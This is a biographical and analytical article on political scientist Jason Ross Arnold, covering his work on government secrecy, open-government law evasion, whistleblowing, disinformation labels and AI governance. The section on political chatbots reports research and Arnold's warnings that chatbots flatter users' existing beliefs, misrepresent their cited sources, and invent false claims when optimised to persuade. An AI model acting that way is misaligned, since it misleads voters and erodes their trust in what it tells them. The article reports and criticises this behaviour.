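# Jason Ross Arnold: from government secrecy to AI governance

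## Education, academic career and the move into AI governance

Jason Ross Arnold is professor and chair of political science at Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), a public university in Richmond. He studies how governments and others hide, release and distort information, and how this affects democracy. His books are *Secrecy in the Sunshine Era* (2014), on how US administrations get around open-government laws; *Whistleblowers, Leakers, and Their Networks* (2019), on people who expose secrets; and *Uncertain Threats* (2025), on the FBI and the New Left, the American protest movement of the 1960s and 1970s. Since 2023 he has also worked on AI governance, the rules and institutions societies use to control artificial intelligence. In August 2025 he published two essays on AI and national security.

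### Education and posts

Arnold earned a BA in communication from the University of Illinois at Chicago. He then switched to political science, earning an MS from the University of Oregon and an MA and PhD from the University of Minnesota, according to his official VCU profile, *Jason Ross Arnold, Ph.D*. He was teaching at VCU by October 2014, when the university's news service interviewed him about his first book.

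Arnold became chair of the department before he became a full professor. VCU's staff page *Jason Arnold, Ph.D*, online by September 2024, listed him as "Associate Professor and Chair", as did its *Faculty* list in May 2025. By July 2025, a newer version of the staff page listed him as professor and chair. This dates his promotion to around the middle of 2025, shortly before the two AI essays came out.

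### From public ignorance to secrecy

Arnold calls his field "information politics". In the VCU News interview *New book reveals excessive government secrecy in the 'sunshine era'* (2014), he described it as a set of questions about democracy and knowledge, including secrecy, whistleblowing, surveillance, public ignorance and political ideologies. Each of these affects what people in a democracy know, or can find out, about how they are governed.

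Arnold's dissertation at Minnesota dealt with the causes and consequences of widespread public ignorance in democratic societies, and he continued with the subject in two 2012 articles. In *Political awareness, corruption perceptions and democratic accountability in Latin America*, Arnold (2012) began with research showing that transparency and democratic accountability can help control corruption. That research covered how open media constrain politicians in much more depth than how a politically ignorant public could hold anyone to account. Arnold argued that citizens can monitor officials effectively only if they perceive corruption accurately, which depends on how well informed they are. If he is right, a government can publish a great deal and still escape punishment from voters who don't follow politics.

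The other article concerned elections. Many political scientists had concluded that worries about how little citizens know were exaggerated. Arnold (2012), in *The electoral consequences of voter ignorance*, drew out an implication of that view, that political history would have gone just as it did even if electorates had known more. This is quite a strong counterfactual claim about election results.

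By then he had begun to turn toward studying government secrecy. He told VCU News that his interest went back to his childhood in the 1980s, when he followed controversies over free speech and government secrecy. He mentioned proposals to censor or regulate art, the secrecy around US involvement in the wars in Central America, and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. He said WikiLeaks, the website that publishes leaked documents, "catalyzed" the project. In April 2010 it released "Collateral Murder", a military video of a US helicopter attack in Baghdad, which the soldier Chelsea Manning had leaked. Around the same time he read *Secrets*, the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

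Both of the immediate prompts he named were leaks. In the same interview he said he was already working on a global study of whistleblowing, the subject of his second book.

### Labeling foreign disinformation

Arnold kept studying what citizens know while he wrote about secrecy. In 2020 he and two VCU colleagues ran an experiment on disclosing who really wrote social media posts, a kind of hidden information that the sunshine laws (the US open-government statutes) do not cover. Platforms mostly fought false posts with warnings about content, such as a note that a claim is disputed. A source alert instead identifies who is behind the account. Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, reasoned that even people with no particular dislike of Russia would hesitate over a post once they learned that a Russian agent posing as,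 say, a Texan had written it.

They recruited 1,483 US adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, on October 22 and 23, 2020, less than two weeks before the presidential election. Each subject first stated a party and a preferred platform. Those who preferred Facebook saw a mock Facebook post, and the rest saw the same message as a mock tweet. Democrats got a message alleging voter suppression by Republicans, and Republicans got one alleging voter fraud by Democrats. The researchers modeled both messages on real disinformation and randomly assigned subjects to see the post with no alert, an alert naming a "foreign government" account, or an alert naming a "Russian government" account. Afterwards, the subjects said whether they thought the post was true and how likely they were to like it, share it, or start or join a conversation about it offline.

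The table gives the effect of each alert compared with no alert. The percentages are reductions in the estimated probability that a subject called the post truthful.

| Group (number of subjects) | Belief, "foreign government" | Belief, "Russian government" | Liking and sharing online | Conversation offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Democrats (518) | No significant effect | 18.6% lower | No effect | Less likely to start one (both alerts) or join one (Russian alert) |
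| Facebook Republicans (539) | No significant effect | No significant effect | No effect | No effect |
| Twitter Democrats (254) | 26.4% lower | 23.2% lower | Less liking (both alerts), less retweeting (Russian alert) | Less likely to start one (general alert) |
| Twitter Republicans (172) | 16.8% lower | 8.3% lower | Less of both (both alerts) | Less likely to join one (general alert) |

On Twitter, alerts made members of both parties more skeptical and less willing to share the post. On Facebook, they had much less effect, and no measurable effect on Republicans. According to Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck's *Experimental conditions and subjects appendix* (2021), the groups of Facebook Republicans had 173 to 184 people each, while the Twitter groups had 52 to 90. Since the alerts worked in the smaller Twitter groups, too few subjects is not an obvious explanation for the null result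 on Facebook.

The authors guessed that the parties differed because Democrats were already worried about Russian interference, so a Russian label confirmed something they believed. Republicans, they suggested, might react more to a label naming China or Iran. They tested neither idea. The comparison is also hard to interpret because only the alert was randomly assigned. Subjects chose their own platform, and the two parties read different messages, so the gap between Facebook Republicans and everyone else could come from the site, the people who prefer it or the post itself.

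There are other reasons for caution. The 8.3% figure for Twitter Republicans comes from comparing 66 people with 54. The offline results are the least reliable. Four groups, two alerts and five outcomes make 40 comparisons, of which about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and several of the offline effects only just pass it. Every outcome is also self-reported, based on a post people saw once in a survey, and people who say they would not share a post may share it anyway. The sample was younger, more male and more educated than the country's population. About 70% had a post-secondary degree, and only 15% were 50 or older.

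Arnold and his coauthors recommended that platforms test a range of source alerts, including country labels, and use probabilistic wording when the evidence of foreign control was incomplete. The evidence usually would be incomplete, because governments that run such accounts try to conceal their control.

### Political chatbots

Five years later Arnold was commenting on AI chatbots, another intermediary between voters and facts. In early December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two papers on whether chatbots can change people's political views. David Rand of Cornell University was a senior author of both.

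For the *Nature* paper, Rand's team asked more than 2,000 Americans to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a scale of 0 to 100, had them talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, and then asked them again. Rand said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the conversations moved people by "a couple of percentage points", more than one would expect from campaign ads. The shifts were larger in parallel experiments in Canada and Poland, and largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Chatbots that gave no evidence persuaded less. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

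For the *Science* paper, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The model's size and the amount of information it had about the person made only a slight difference to how persuasive it was. Training and instructing the model to present evidence made the largest difference. According to Rand, chatbots persuade better when they make more factual claims, but they start to invent claims once they run out of accurate ones.

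Arnold gave his view of the risks twice, in Newsweek's *Why Chatbots Could Influence the Next Election* (2025) on December 4 and then in February 2026 in VCU News' *Here are five primary dangers from political AI chatbots*, an interview that the two papers prompted. He listed these dangers for Newsweek:

- Misgrounding: a chatbot cites a real source for a claim that the source does not support.
- Sycophancy: it reinforces what the user already believes.
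- Subtle bias in framing and emphasis, which users miss because they assume that chatbots are neutral.
- Persuasiveness over accuracy: developers often optimize the systems for rhetorical effect more than for factual precision.
- Cognitive offloading: voters lean on AI summaries and lose the habit of judging for themselves.

Asked in February which near-term danger to voters worried him most, he picked the reinforcement of existing beliefs, because it deepens echo chambers in countries that are already polarized. He also warned that a few corporations, or governments with weak democratic constraints, could control the chatbots everyone uses and shape public debate in ways citizens can't see or contest. That danger had not been on the December list, and it is closer to his work on secrecy than the others are.

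The papers fit Arnold's point about persuasion and accuracy well. He told Newsweek that the models are "becoming more convincing faster than they are becoming accurate." The experiments did not measure that trend, but they did find that pushing chatbots to persuade can lead them to make false claims. The papers have little bearing on sycophancy, since the researchers told the chatbots which side to argue for, and the chatbots won over some opponents as well as strengthening supporters' views. Arnold also warned VCU News of disinformation personalized at scale. The *Science* paper weakens his concern about personalization, because personal information about the user added little persuasive power, but it does not weaken his concern about scale.

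His evidence on misgrounding was a *Nature Communications* paper, which reported that roughly 50% to 90% of chatbot answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Arnold said the problem "carries over directly" to politics, which is plausible, though he gave no figures for political questions.

In the *Nature* results, the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, a finding that connects to his dissertation. But Arnold thought chatbots could also help these people by fitting explanations to what they already know and cutting the time it takes to learn the basics. Chatbots can also put a dense ballot measure into plain English, which might reduce "roll-off", where people vote for the top offices and leave the rest of the ballot blank. In local races with hardly any news coverage, they could provide information that voters would otherwise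 lack. He said these benefits depend on the information being reliable and on the chatbot not nudging anyone toward a preference.

He advised voters to treat a chatbot as a starting point and check its claims elsewhere. He also suggested changing the settings, since many systems accept standing instructions to avoid flattery, correct errors plainly and put accuracy ahead of agreement. He did not think this would cure the problem. He said that we are "far better at building these systems than at governing them", and he considered the long-run risks to democracy more serious than many people appreciate.

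### The move into AI

Arnold's AI work began at least two years before these interviews, with a student research team. In 2023 VCU's Transformative Learning Fund, which supports undergraduates in faculty-led research, distributed $200,000 in its first competition to set up Vertically Integrated Projects (VIPs). In a VIP, undergraduates join faculty and graduate students on a multiyear research project as part of their coursework. VCU's *Transformative Learning Fund projects* lists seven teams started with this money, including AI Governance and Ethics, which Arnold leads with Milos Manic, a VCU computer scientist. The "VIP Awards, 2023" on Arnold's profile is therefore the grant that launched the team.

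The team was to study the social, political and economic effects of AI, develop governance frameworks, and build technology to help citizens during and after a transition to "transformational AI". Its first topics included machine-enabled deception and how to detect it, AI policy in the US, the EU and China, government transparency and accountability, populist backlashes, and public opinion. Arnold had worked on deception, transparency and public opinion for years.

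His job descriptions changed soon after. By September 2024, his VCU staff page listed his research subjects as disinformation, surveillance, secrecy, counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies), public ignorance "and, more recently, AI governance". By May 2025, "A.I. Governance and Ethics" was the first of his fields on the department's VCU faculty list. He teaches a course of the same name and another called "Secrecy, Surveillance, Spies, and Lies", and he is a faculty fellow of the VCU Cybersecurity Center. He also had an affiliated appointment in computer science by August 6, 2025, when the national-security outlet War on the Rocks published his *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). The second essay, on whether rival states can tell how far along each other's AI development is, appeared in AI Frontiers eight days later.

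Arnold explained in 2014 why he began studying secrecy, but he has not publicly explained why he turned to AI. The closest he comes is in the War on the Rocks essay, where he connects the two subjects by writing that, as a longtime critic of excessive secrecy, he values transparency "deeply" but also understands its limits in the face of urgent security risks.

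## When government secrecy is excessive, and how officials evade open-government laws

Arnold (2014), in *Secrecy in the Sunshine Era*, argued that US officials still too often hide information by default, despite laws that promised open government. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, quoted his view that the laws "placed serious constraints on executive branch officials". But every administration he studied, from Reagan's to Obama's first term, found ways around them.

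### The sunshine laws

The three main statutes give the public access to different parts of the government. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, covers documents. According to HuffPost's summary, it lets people inspect public records and lets courts review an agency's refusal. Agencies can withhold records that fit an exemption, such as the one for properly classified information.

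The other two laws cover meetings. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires multi-member commissions, such as the Federal Communications Commission, to meet in public unless they have specific grounds for closing a meeting. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers panels that bring in outsiders to advise the president or an agency. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report for Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 such panels in fiscal year 2023. Congress passed FACA because the panels had multiplied and often worked out of public view, which gave private interests a chance to shape policy.

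FACA's main demands, most of which appear in the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), are these:

- The committee must file a charter that defines its mission and duties before it meets.
- Its members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints.
- It must announce its meetings in advance and let the public attend. The president can waive the published notice for national security reasons.
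- It must keep detailed minutes and make its drafts, working papers and reports available, subject to FOIA.
- A federal official must approve each meeting in advance and attend it.

A committee may close part of a meeting on the grounds listed in the Sunshine Act, but the president or the agency head must give the reasons in writing. The exemption that matters most for Arnold's argument is that FACA does not apply to a committee made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

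### Necessary and unnecessary secrets

Arnold accepts that governments need some secrets. He told VCU News that critics and defenders of secrecy tend to agree on the general categories of legitimate secrets, including military operations and citizens' private data. But a document in one of these categories may not deserve protection, so officials also have to ask whether releasing the specific information in it would do harm.

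It is easy to justify keeping the procedures and passwords for launching nuclear missiles secret. Anyone who obtained them might be able to do enormous damage, and voters can judge nuclear policy without them.

Troop movements are also an accepted category of secret, at least during a war. Yet the Army fought for years to keep records of troop movements in the First World War secret, and it took a long lawsuit to get some of them released, in roughly the mid-1990s. Armies hide troop movements so that the enemy can't use them to attack, and that reason had disappeared decades earlier. In Arnold's view, a secret can be necessary when an official creates it but become excessive later, so someone has to keep checking whether it is still needed.

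Arnold also considers a harder case, "secret law", by which he means legal memos that tell presidents how to follow, or not follow, statutes. He accepts that a memo can contain legitimately classified facts, but he objects when the government also hides the legal reasoning. For example, the government could black out the names of targets in a memo on a surveillance program and still publish the memo's interpretation of a statute. If the executive acts on an interpretation that nobody else can see, Congress doesn't know that it may need to amend the statute, and people affected by the program have little chance of challenging it in court.

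There are two reasonable objections to publication. The legal question itself sometimes reveals the operation, and lawyers may write less candidly if they expect their memos to be published. The second objection is fairly strong for advice that a president rejects, but much weaker once the government relies on a memo, because the memo then functions as a rule.

Some of Arnold's other examples fall well outside any accepted category of secrets. According to the publisher's description on Legal History Blog, officials treated the health effects of Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, as too "sensitive" for the public. They did the same with antibiotic-resistant bacteria leaking from Midwestern hog farms. Agencies can suppress such information by labeling it "sensitive but unclassified".

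Arnold said most people would forgive occasional mistakes and even a little unwarranted caution. He objects to officials automatically concealing anything that comes near an accepted category. Nobody has a good measure of how often this happens. The Nation's *The Original Sin Is We Classify Too Much* gave insiders' estimates that between 50% and 90% of classified documents could safely be public, with about 50 million classification decisions a year. Such a wide range suggests rough guesses, but even the lowest estimate would mean a very large number of unnecessary secrets.

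### Why officials keep too many secrets

Some of the causes Arnold identified are more or less constant. Bureaucracies hide information to gain influence within the government, a tendency that the sociologist Max Weber attributed to their "sure power instinct". Many individual officials sincerely want to reduce risks to national security, while others are overworked or cautious and find it safer to withhold information. Some want to protect powerful outside interests or conceal embarrassing or criminal acts. Arnold cited Erwin Griswold, who, as Nixon's solicitor general, had argued the government's case against publication of the Pentagon Papers. Griswold later attributed much excessive secrecy to the wish to hide government embarrassments.

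These pressures exist under every president, so they can't explain why some administrations are more secretive than others. Arnold attributes the differences to how aggressively each administration circumvented the open-government laws. Much of the book describes those tactics, with chapters on FACA, secret law, secrecy in the courts, the suppression of science, and what officials do "when all else fails", such as shredding, burning and deleting records.

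### How task forces avoid FACA

FACA applies once a committee has at least one member from outside the federal government. An administration that wants private advice from, say, company executives can avoid the law through what Arnold calls a word game, appointing only officials as members and inviting the executives as "guests". The guests might attend meetings, propose policies and argue for them, but the committee is still exempt because its official members all work for the federal government.

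Officials can evade the statute this way because it gives no guidance on what "composed" means, as Fletcher's *Cheney v. United States District Court* pointed out. Courts had to decide when an outsider counts as a member, and they gave two rather different answers.

The first came from a dispute over President Clinton's health care task force, which Hillary Clinton chaired. Its other members were cabinet secretaries and senior White House officials. A supporting working group had about 300 permanent federal employees, about 40 temporary ones and various consultants, according to the House Committee on Government Reform minority staff's *Comparison of Vice President Cheney's Energy Task Force* (2002). A doctors' association sued in February 1993. In June the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the task force was exempt but sent the case back for more evidence about the private consultants.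 It reasoned that outsiders could become de facto members if their role made them "functionally indistinguishable" from the official ones. The White House released the working group's documents in 1994.

The second answer was much more favorable to secrecy. In January 2001 President George W. Bush created an energy task force under Vice President Dick Cheney, with only federal officials as named members. *Whose Energy Policy?* (Penrod, 2004) recounts how Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club, groups from opposite political sides, sued after media reports that energy executives had access to the task force. They argued that the executives had been de facto members. In May 2005 the appeals court disagreed, holding that an outsider with "neither a vote nor a veto" over the committee's advice was not a member, even after presenting important information (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press,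 *No openness required for Cheney energy task force*, 2005). Under the ruling, officials could stay exempt fairly simply by hearing from outsiders without giving them a vote or a veto.

Officials can also slow down a lawsuit while hurrying to complete the task force's work, a tactic Arnold calls "running out the clock". By the time a judge rules, the panel has given its advice, and the public can no longer attend its meetings or influence its recommendations. In the Clinton case, the appeals court ruled after the task force's 100-day deadline for preparing legislation had passed. The energy task force finished its work within months, while the litigation went on until 2005. Neither timeline proves that officials stalled on purpose.

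### Closing the gaps

Arnold proposed two amendments to FACA. One would define terms that officials have strategically misread, starting with "members". He did not give a wording in the VCU interview. One possibility would be to count anyone who regularly takes part in a committee's deliberations, whether or not that person can vote. This would cover a guest who helps write policy, but Congress would have to draft it carefully so that officials could still hear from an expert without making the expert a member.

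A better definition might not settle the matter for presidential committees. The court in the Cheney case read FACA narrowly partly to avoid intruding on the president's constitutional powers. If Congress removed the ambiguity, judges would have to decide whether Congress can force a president to open such meetings at all. *Fixing FACA* (Mongan, 2005), published the year of the ruling, argued for the opposite approach, exempting presidential advisory committees from judicial review under the act.

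To counter delay, Arnold proposed explicitly authorizing judges to halt a task force's work until a court order or a settlement, with rare and clearly specified exceptions. An administration that wanted the task force's recommendations quickly would then gain nothing by dragging out the case. Judges can already issue injunctions, but usually only if plaintiffs show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Arnold did not say how strong a case plaintiffs would need under his proposal, and if filing a suit were enough, opponents could halt the work of any committee they disliked.

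The injunction also works only if people find out in time. It might have helped in the Clinton case, where the doctors sued within weeks. It would have been useless against the energy task force, which had already issued its report before the two groups sued.

A current lawsuit over a Pentagon panel raises both problems. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Meridian to study future warfare, with recommendations due by January 28, 2027. Its announced members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, leaders of major defense contractors, according to CREW, Public Citizen and Project On Government Oversight's *Complaint* (2026). The three watchdog groups sued on November 2, alleging that the panel had no public charter, lacked balance and had already met at least twice in private. Two weeks later they asked the court to halt the panel's work, order its records preserved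 and stop the Pentagon from relying on its advice, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026). The project is supposed to take 120 days, so it could finish before the court rules, even if the case moves at an ordinary pace.

The terminology is also in dispute. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight told Federal News Network, in *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), that the department was presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service". If Amey is right, this is a new version of the word game, and to stop it Congress would have to tighten the definition of "committee" as well as that of "members".

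### Auditing the people who classify

The FACA amendments would do little to change the routine caution of officials who handle documents. Arnold proposed random audits of these officials by their supervisors and by interagency bodies such as the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors the classification system. The government already evaluates whether they protect secrets. Arnold wanted evaluators to check for unnecessary secrecy too, and to link the results to promotions and raises, which would give officials who now see only risk in releasing a document a reason to worry about withholding it.

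It isn't clear that this would work. The Brennan Center for Justice made a related proposal, which would have officials write a short explanation each time they classified something. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, the Federation of American Scientists doubted that this would work, because probably very few officials knowingly abuse their authority, and it isn't hard to invent a rationale for a questionable decision. This objection applies somewhat less to Arnold's audits, since another person would judge the rationale and the official could lose a raise over a bad one. But a supervisor from the same agency may share the official's caution, so the outside auditors are probably the more important part of his plan.

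Herbert Lin proposed a different incentive in a 2014 article that the federation summarized alongside Arnold's book. Lin wanted to assign a cost to classifying each document, weighted by its importance, so that agencies would have to budget for classification and decision-makers would benefit from doing less of it. This would put pressure on every decision, whereas audits reach only a sample. But it could lead officials to release something dangerous because they had used up their budget, and an auditor who examines the actual document is less likely to encourage that mistake.

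Neither scheme would do much about secrecy ordered from the top, because an official who follows White House instructions to withhold a legal memo is unlikely to lose a promotion for it.

### Evidence and the comparison of administrations

The political scientist Joseph Uscinski and the historian Rhodri Jeffreys-Jones reviewed Arnold's book in academic journals in 2015. The Federation of American Scientists listed it among notable recent works on secrecy and remarked that good books on the subject are hard to write. One difficulty is that much of the evidence is hidden.

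Arnold recognized at the start that he could not observe every secret or evasion of the law. He searched the public record for what leaks, lawsuits, investigative journalism and the sunshine laws themselves had revealed, and found hundreds of pieces of evidence. He then combined this evidence with interviews, newspaper articles and government documents to reconstruct individual conflicts over secrecy as fully as he could.

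This method can show that a tactic existed and how it worked, but not what share of government secrets are excessive or whether that share rose or fell. The cases are also not a random sample. The best-kept secrets are missing, and an administration that faced more leaks or more determined litigants could look worse than an equally secretive one because it would leave more evidence behind. Recent administrations may look better than they were because more of their records are still closed.

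These problems matter most for ranking presidents, and Arnold's comparison was fairly cautious. He thought the Bush-Cheney administration had "definitely earned" its reputation for secrecy, but that other administrations, including Clinton's and Obama's, "did not fare too well" on some of the dimensions he examined. He concluded more broadly that all of them twisted the statutes when they thought it necessary and departed from their own promises of transparency. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it would support a ranking, because a few well-documented evasions per administration are enough to establish it. The conclusion also counts against blaming excessive secrecy on one party or on the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, since Arnold found such secrecy under Republicans and Democrats well before then.

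## When a leak is justified, and what intelligence agencies can know

When officials keep too many secrets, the public often learns about them only through unauthorized disclosures. In *Whistleblowers, Leakers, and Their Networks*, Arnold (2019) tries to work out when such disclosures are justified. He calls them all "secret-spilling," a neutral term. According to the publisher's description, he starts from the common intuition that whistleblowers are secret-spillers who decided wisely, then looks for a reliable way to tell them from mere leakers.

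### The tests

Martin (2021), in *A review of Jason Ross Arnold’s book Whistleblowers, Leakers, and their Networks*, described the requirements that Arnold sets for anyone who wants to be called a whistleblower:

- Evidence: the material must really support the accusation. Arnold suggests asking whether it would persuade a jury to convict the accused, or at least justify some other sanction.
- Harm: the person must assess the possible damage beforehand, including damage to the organization they are exposing.
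- Limited disclosure: the person should release no more than necessary.

Suppose an official has a thousand classified documents, and ten of them show that an agency wiretapped a judge. Under the first test, the official has to consider innocent explanations, such as a warrant that the ten documents don't mention. Under the second, they have to check whether publication would expose an informant. If a leak still seems justified, the third test allows them to release the ten documents, with names removed where possible, but not the other 990. Arnold would also like people to try internal channels before going public.

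The evidence test is stricter than the usual legal one. The Government Accountability Project's *What is a Whistleblower?* gives a common legal definition, which covers someone who "reasonably believes" that the information shows wrongdoing, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. Arnold expected wider use of his standard to reduce leaking, because people would more often decide against it if they thought harder about their evidence and the harm that disclosure could do.

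### Networks

Arnold thinks the usual story of a leak, in which one person walks off with documents and changes history, is nearly always incomplete. In *Expert on leaking*, a 2017 VCU News interview, he said he had been compiling a database of all known leakers and whistleblowers worldwide and had begun to map the people around them. Edward Snowden, who in 2013 leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, started with a few journalists. By the time of the interview, Arnold thought Snowden's network included hundreds of people and organizations. Daniel Ellsberg also had collaborators.

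One chapter of the book deals with *A Chronicle of Current Events*, which human rights activists in the Soviet Union published from 1968 until the early 1980s. It reported arrests, political trials and conditions in the labor camps, and it circulated as samizdat, banned writing that readers retyped and passed to people they trusted. The editors asked readers with information to pass it to whoever had given them their copy, so that it would travel back along the chain. A prisoner with no way to publish news of a hunger strike could then get it to an editor in Moscow who had no way into the camp. The chain also gave participants some protection, since most knew only the people next to them.

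In Arnold's account, people at the *Chronicle* could count as whistleblowers without thinking of themselves that way. He said he had at first looked "too intently" for people who used the word, and so had missed networks that did the same work under other names. His book also covers Amnesty International and other human rights organizations, animal welfare activists, and online groups such as the hacker collective Anonymous. His concept is unusually broad in that it includes outsiders, whereas the Hannah Arendt Center's *Who is a Whistleblower?*, for example, restricts the term to insiders. But he excludes anyone, insider or outsider, whose disclosure fails his tests.

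### Snowden and WikiLeaks

Arnold's opinion of Snowden got worse over time. He told VCU News that he had never considered Snowden's actions simply good or bad, but that his first reaction was more positive than negative. The early disclosures described domestic surveillance and the NSA's work with American companies. The first revealed a database of Americans' phone call records, which Arnold thought might be unconstitutional. He admitted that he was also affected by the drama of Snowden hiding in Hong Kong and then getting stuck in a Moscow airport. In his video, Snowden came across as sincere about constitutional values.

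Arnold became more skeptical as he went through Snowden's choices one by one. He said most people do not realize that almost all of the disclosures concerned NSA programs aimed at foreigners, and gave the example of a program that intercepted Taliban emails near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. He began to question particular leaks and then the whole enterprise, and by 2017 he was "generally more negative than positive" about it.

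The tests help explain why it is hard to reach a single verdict on Snowden. The phone records leak does fairly well on them. It rested on a short court order that proved the program existed, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized it. The Taliban leak does badly, because reading an enemy's email during a war is part of the NSA's job, and publication could warn the agency's targets. Someone could reasonably approve of the first disclosure and condemn the second. The Washington Post's editorial board took a similar position in September 2016, defending Snowden's prosecution but accepting that some of what he leaked was worthwhile (Fortune, 2016).

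Even the phone records leak is hard to justify under the jury standard. The secret intelligence court had approved the program, so it is hard to imagine a jury convicting the officials who ran it. Taken literally, the standard would rule out exposing a program that rests on secret law, the hidden legal reasoning that Arnold himself considers excessive secrecy. In the 2017 interview he used a looser criterion, saying that a leak about President Trump or his associates would be justified if it showed "clear abuses of public authority". That criterion would suit secret law better, though people would still disagree about what counts as an abuse.

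Arnold judged WikiLeaks more harshly. He had once hoped it would publish unnecessary secrets responsibly and protect its sources with encryption. By 2017 he thought it had been "incredibly irresponsible". He had also moved closer to the view that it was a front for Russian intelligence, "whether witting or unwitting", and considered it a willing collaborator in operations such as the hacking of the Democratic National Committee.

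The public evidence supports some parts of Arnold's judgment better than others. WikiLeaks did distribute material that Russian military intelligence had hacked from Democratic organizations, as the Hannah Arendt Center noted. That doesn't establish that Russia controlled WikiLeaks, and the word "unwitting" makes the thesis hard to test, because it might apply to any publisher that accepts a useful leak from a spy agency. The 2016 episode also doesn't settle whether Chelsea Manning's leaks to WikiLeaks in 2010 were justified. Arnold thought that people greatly overstated the effect of the stolen emails on the election, and that Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server probably influenced far more voters.

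### Martin's objections

Martin reviewed the book for the newsletter of Whistleblowers Australia. He found the material on activist networks useful but considered Arnold's concept of whistleblowing "peculiar". He reported that Arnold judges both Snowden and WikiLeaks to fall well short of the book's requirements, and thought Arnold sounded like a prosecutor for the US government.

Part of his complaint is that the tests are too strict. Arnold would presumably answer that they are meant to discourage people, since a mistaken disclosure can do irreversible harm. That is a good answer for someone about to publish military secrets, but a weaker one for an employee who has seen signs of fraud and cannot demand the remaining records. Few such employees could prove their case to a jury, and an investigator might need their tip to find the proof. A sensible compromise would require stronger evidence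 for publication than for a confidential report to an inspector. Arnold's framework may already allow this, because the publisher describes it as guidance on unauthorized disclosures.

Martin also accused Arnold of accepting everything intelligence officials claimed. Arnold's reason for changing his mind about Snowden partly answers this, because anyone can check in the published documents whether a program was aimed at foreigners. The harm test is harder to check. In 2016 the House intelligence committee released three pages of a classified report, which accused Snowden of doing "tremendous damage to national security". Barton Gellman, who had received and reported on the leaks for the Washington Post, called the report "one-sided" and "incurious", according to The Century Foundation. The committee oversees the agencies that Snowden embarrassed, so both it and Gellman had a stake in how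 the harm was judged. Because the public could not read the rest of the report, outsiders who want to weigh the harm have to decide how far to trust them.

The distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance has a further problem. Martin pointed out that Arnold considers harm from the perspective of US national security and doesn't discuss what happens when protecting it hurts other countries. He gave the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example, and regretted that the book left out Katharine Gun in Britain and Andrew Wilkie in Australia, who both blew the whistle over the war. Arnold's Taliban example is the easiest case for his position. "Foreign" surveillance can also mean spying on allied governments or on ordinary people who aren't American, and his stated reasons don't show that exposing this would be wrong.

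The objection about journalists is probably Martin's best, because it uses Arnold's own theory. If networks expose secrets, the reporters and editors who choose what to publish should share responsibility for the results, yet Martin found that Arnold put the burden on the leaker. Snowden gave journalists far more documents than they published and left much of the selection to them. If handing over the archive counts as releasing it, he failed the third test at that point. If only publication counts, the test applies mainly to the journalists, including those at the Post, whose editorial board wanted the paper's source prosecuted. Arnold does consider the rest of the network. He spoke of his position on "the Snowden network", he condemned WikiLeaks as a publisher, and the book's guidance is meant for would-be whistleblowers "and their collaborators", but none of this explains how to divide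 the blame between a source and a newspaper.

Martin also complained that the book overlooks employees who raise concerns inside their organization, as most who speak up in the public interest do first. Many of them, he argued, think they are just doing their jobs and realize they are whistleblowers only once the reprisals start, so they had no occasion to weigh the consequences of spilling a secret. The book also leaves out powerful officials who leak for personal or political advantage. Martin suggested *Secret-spilling* as a better title, and Arnold's working title had begun with "Secret-Spillers".

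Arnold has discussed both groups briefly elsewhere. In *The House has opened an impeachment inquiry. What's next?* (VCU News, 2019), he credited a single intelligence official with bringing to light Trump's call to Ukraine's president, in which Trump appeared to seek an investigation of Joe Biden. The official used authorized procedures. Members of Congress then pressed for more information, and Wall Street Journal reporters found out about the withheld aid. The case is a good example of an insider who started with official channels and a network that uncovered the rest. On officials with an agenda, he said in 2017 that gossipy leaks were common in new administrations, but he did not apply his tests to them. These remarks show that he knew about the cases Martin had in mind, but they don't fill the gap in the book.

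### The FBI and the New Left

Arnold said in an interview that following the Snowden case made him realize he needed to study intelligence intensively, including the agencies, their history and what he called the "never-ending, global spy war". Eight years later, in *Uncertain Threats* (Arnold, 2025), he reexamined the FBI's counterintelligence investigations of New Left leaders, many of whom belonged to Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the best-known radical student organization of the 1960s.

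The publisher's description of *Uncertain Threats* says that scholars have rightly emphasized the FBI's political overreach, constitutional violations and institutional self-interest. It adds that newly declassified documents show the bureau also had a stream of intelligence, "often fragmentary, sometimes credible", about the activists' ties to Cuba, North Vietnam and other Communist powers. Many scholars, it says, had overlooked or discounted these ties. One chapter covers the foreign intelligence purposes of the Venceremos Brigade, which took American volunteers to Cuba to do farm and construction work. The FBI suspected that Cuba was using these trips to indoctrinate Americans and train them in guerrilla warfare.

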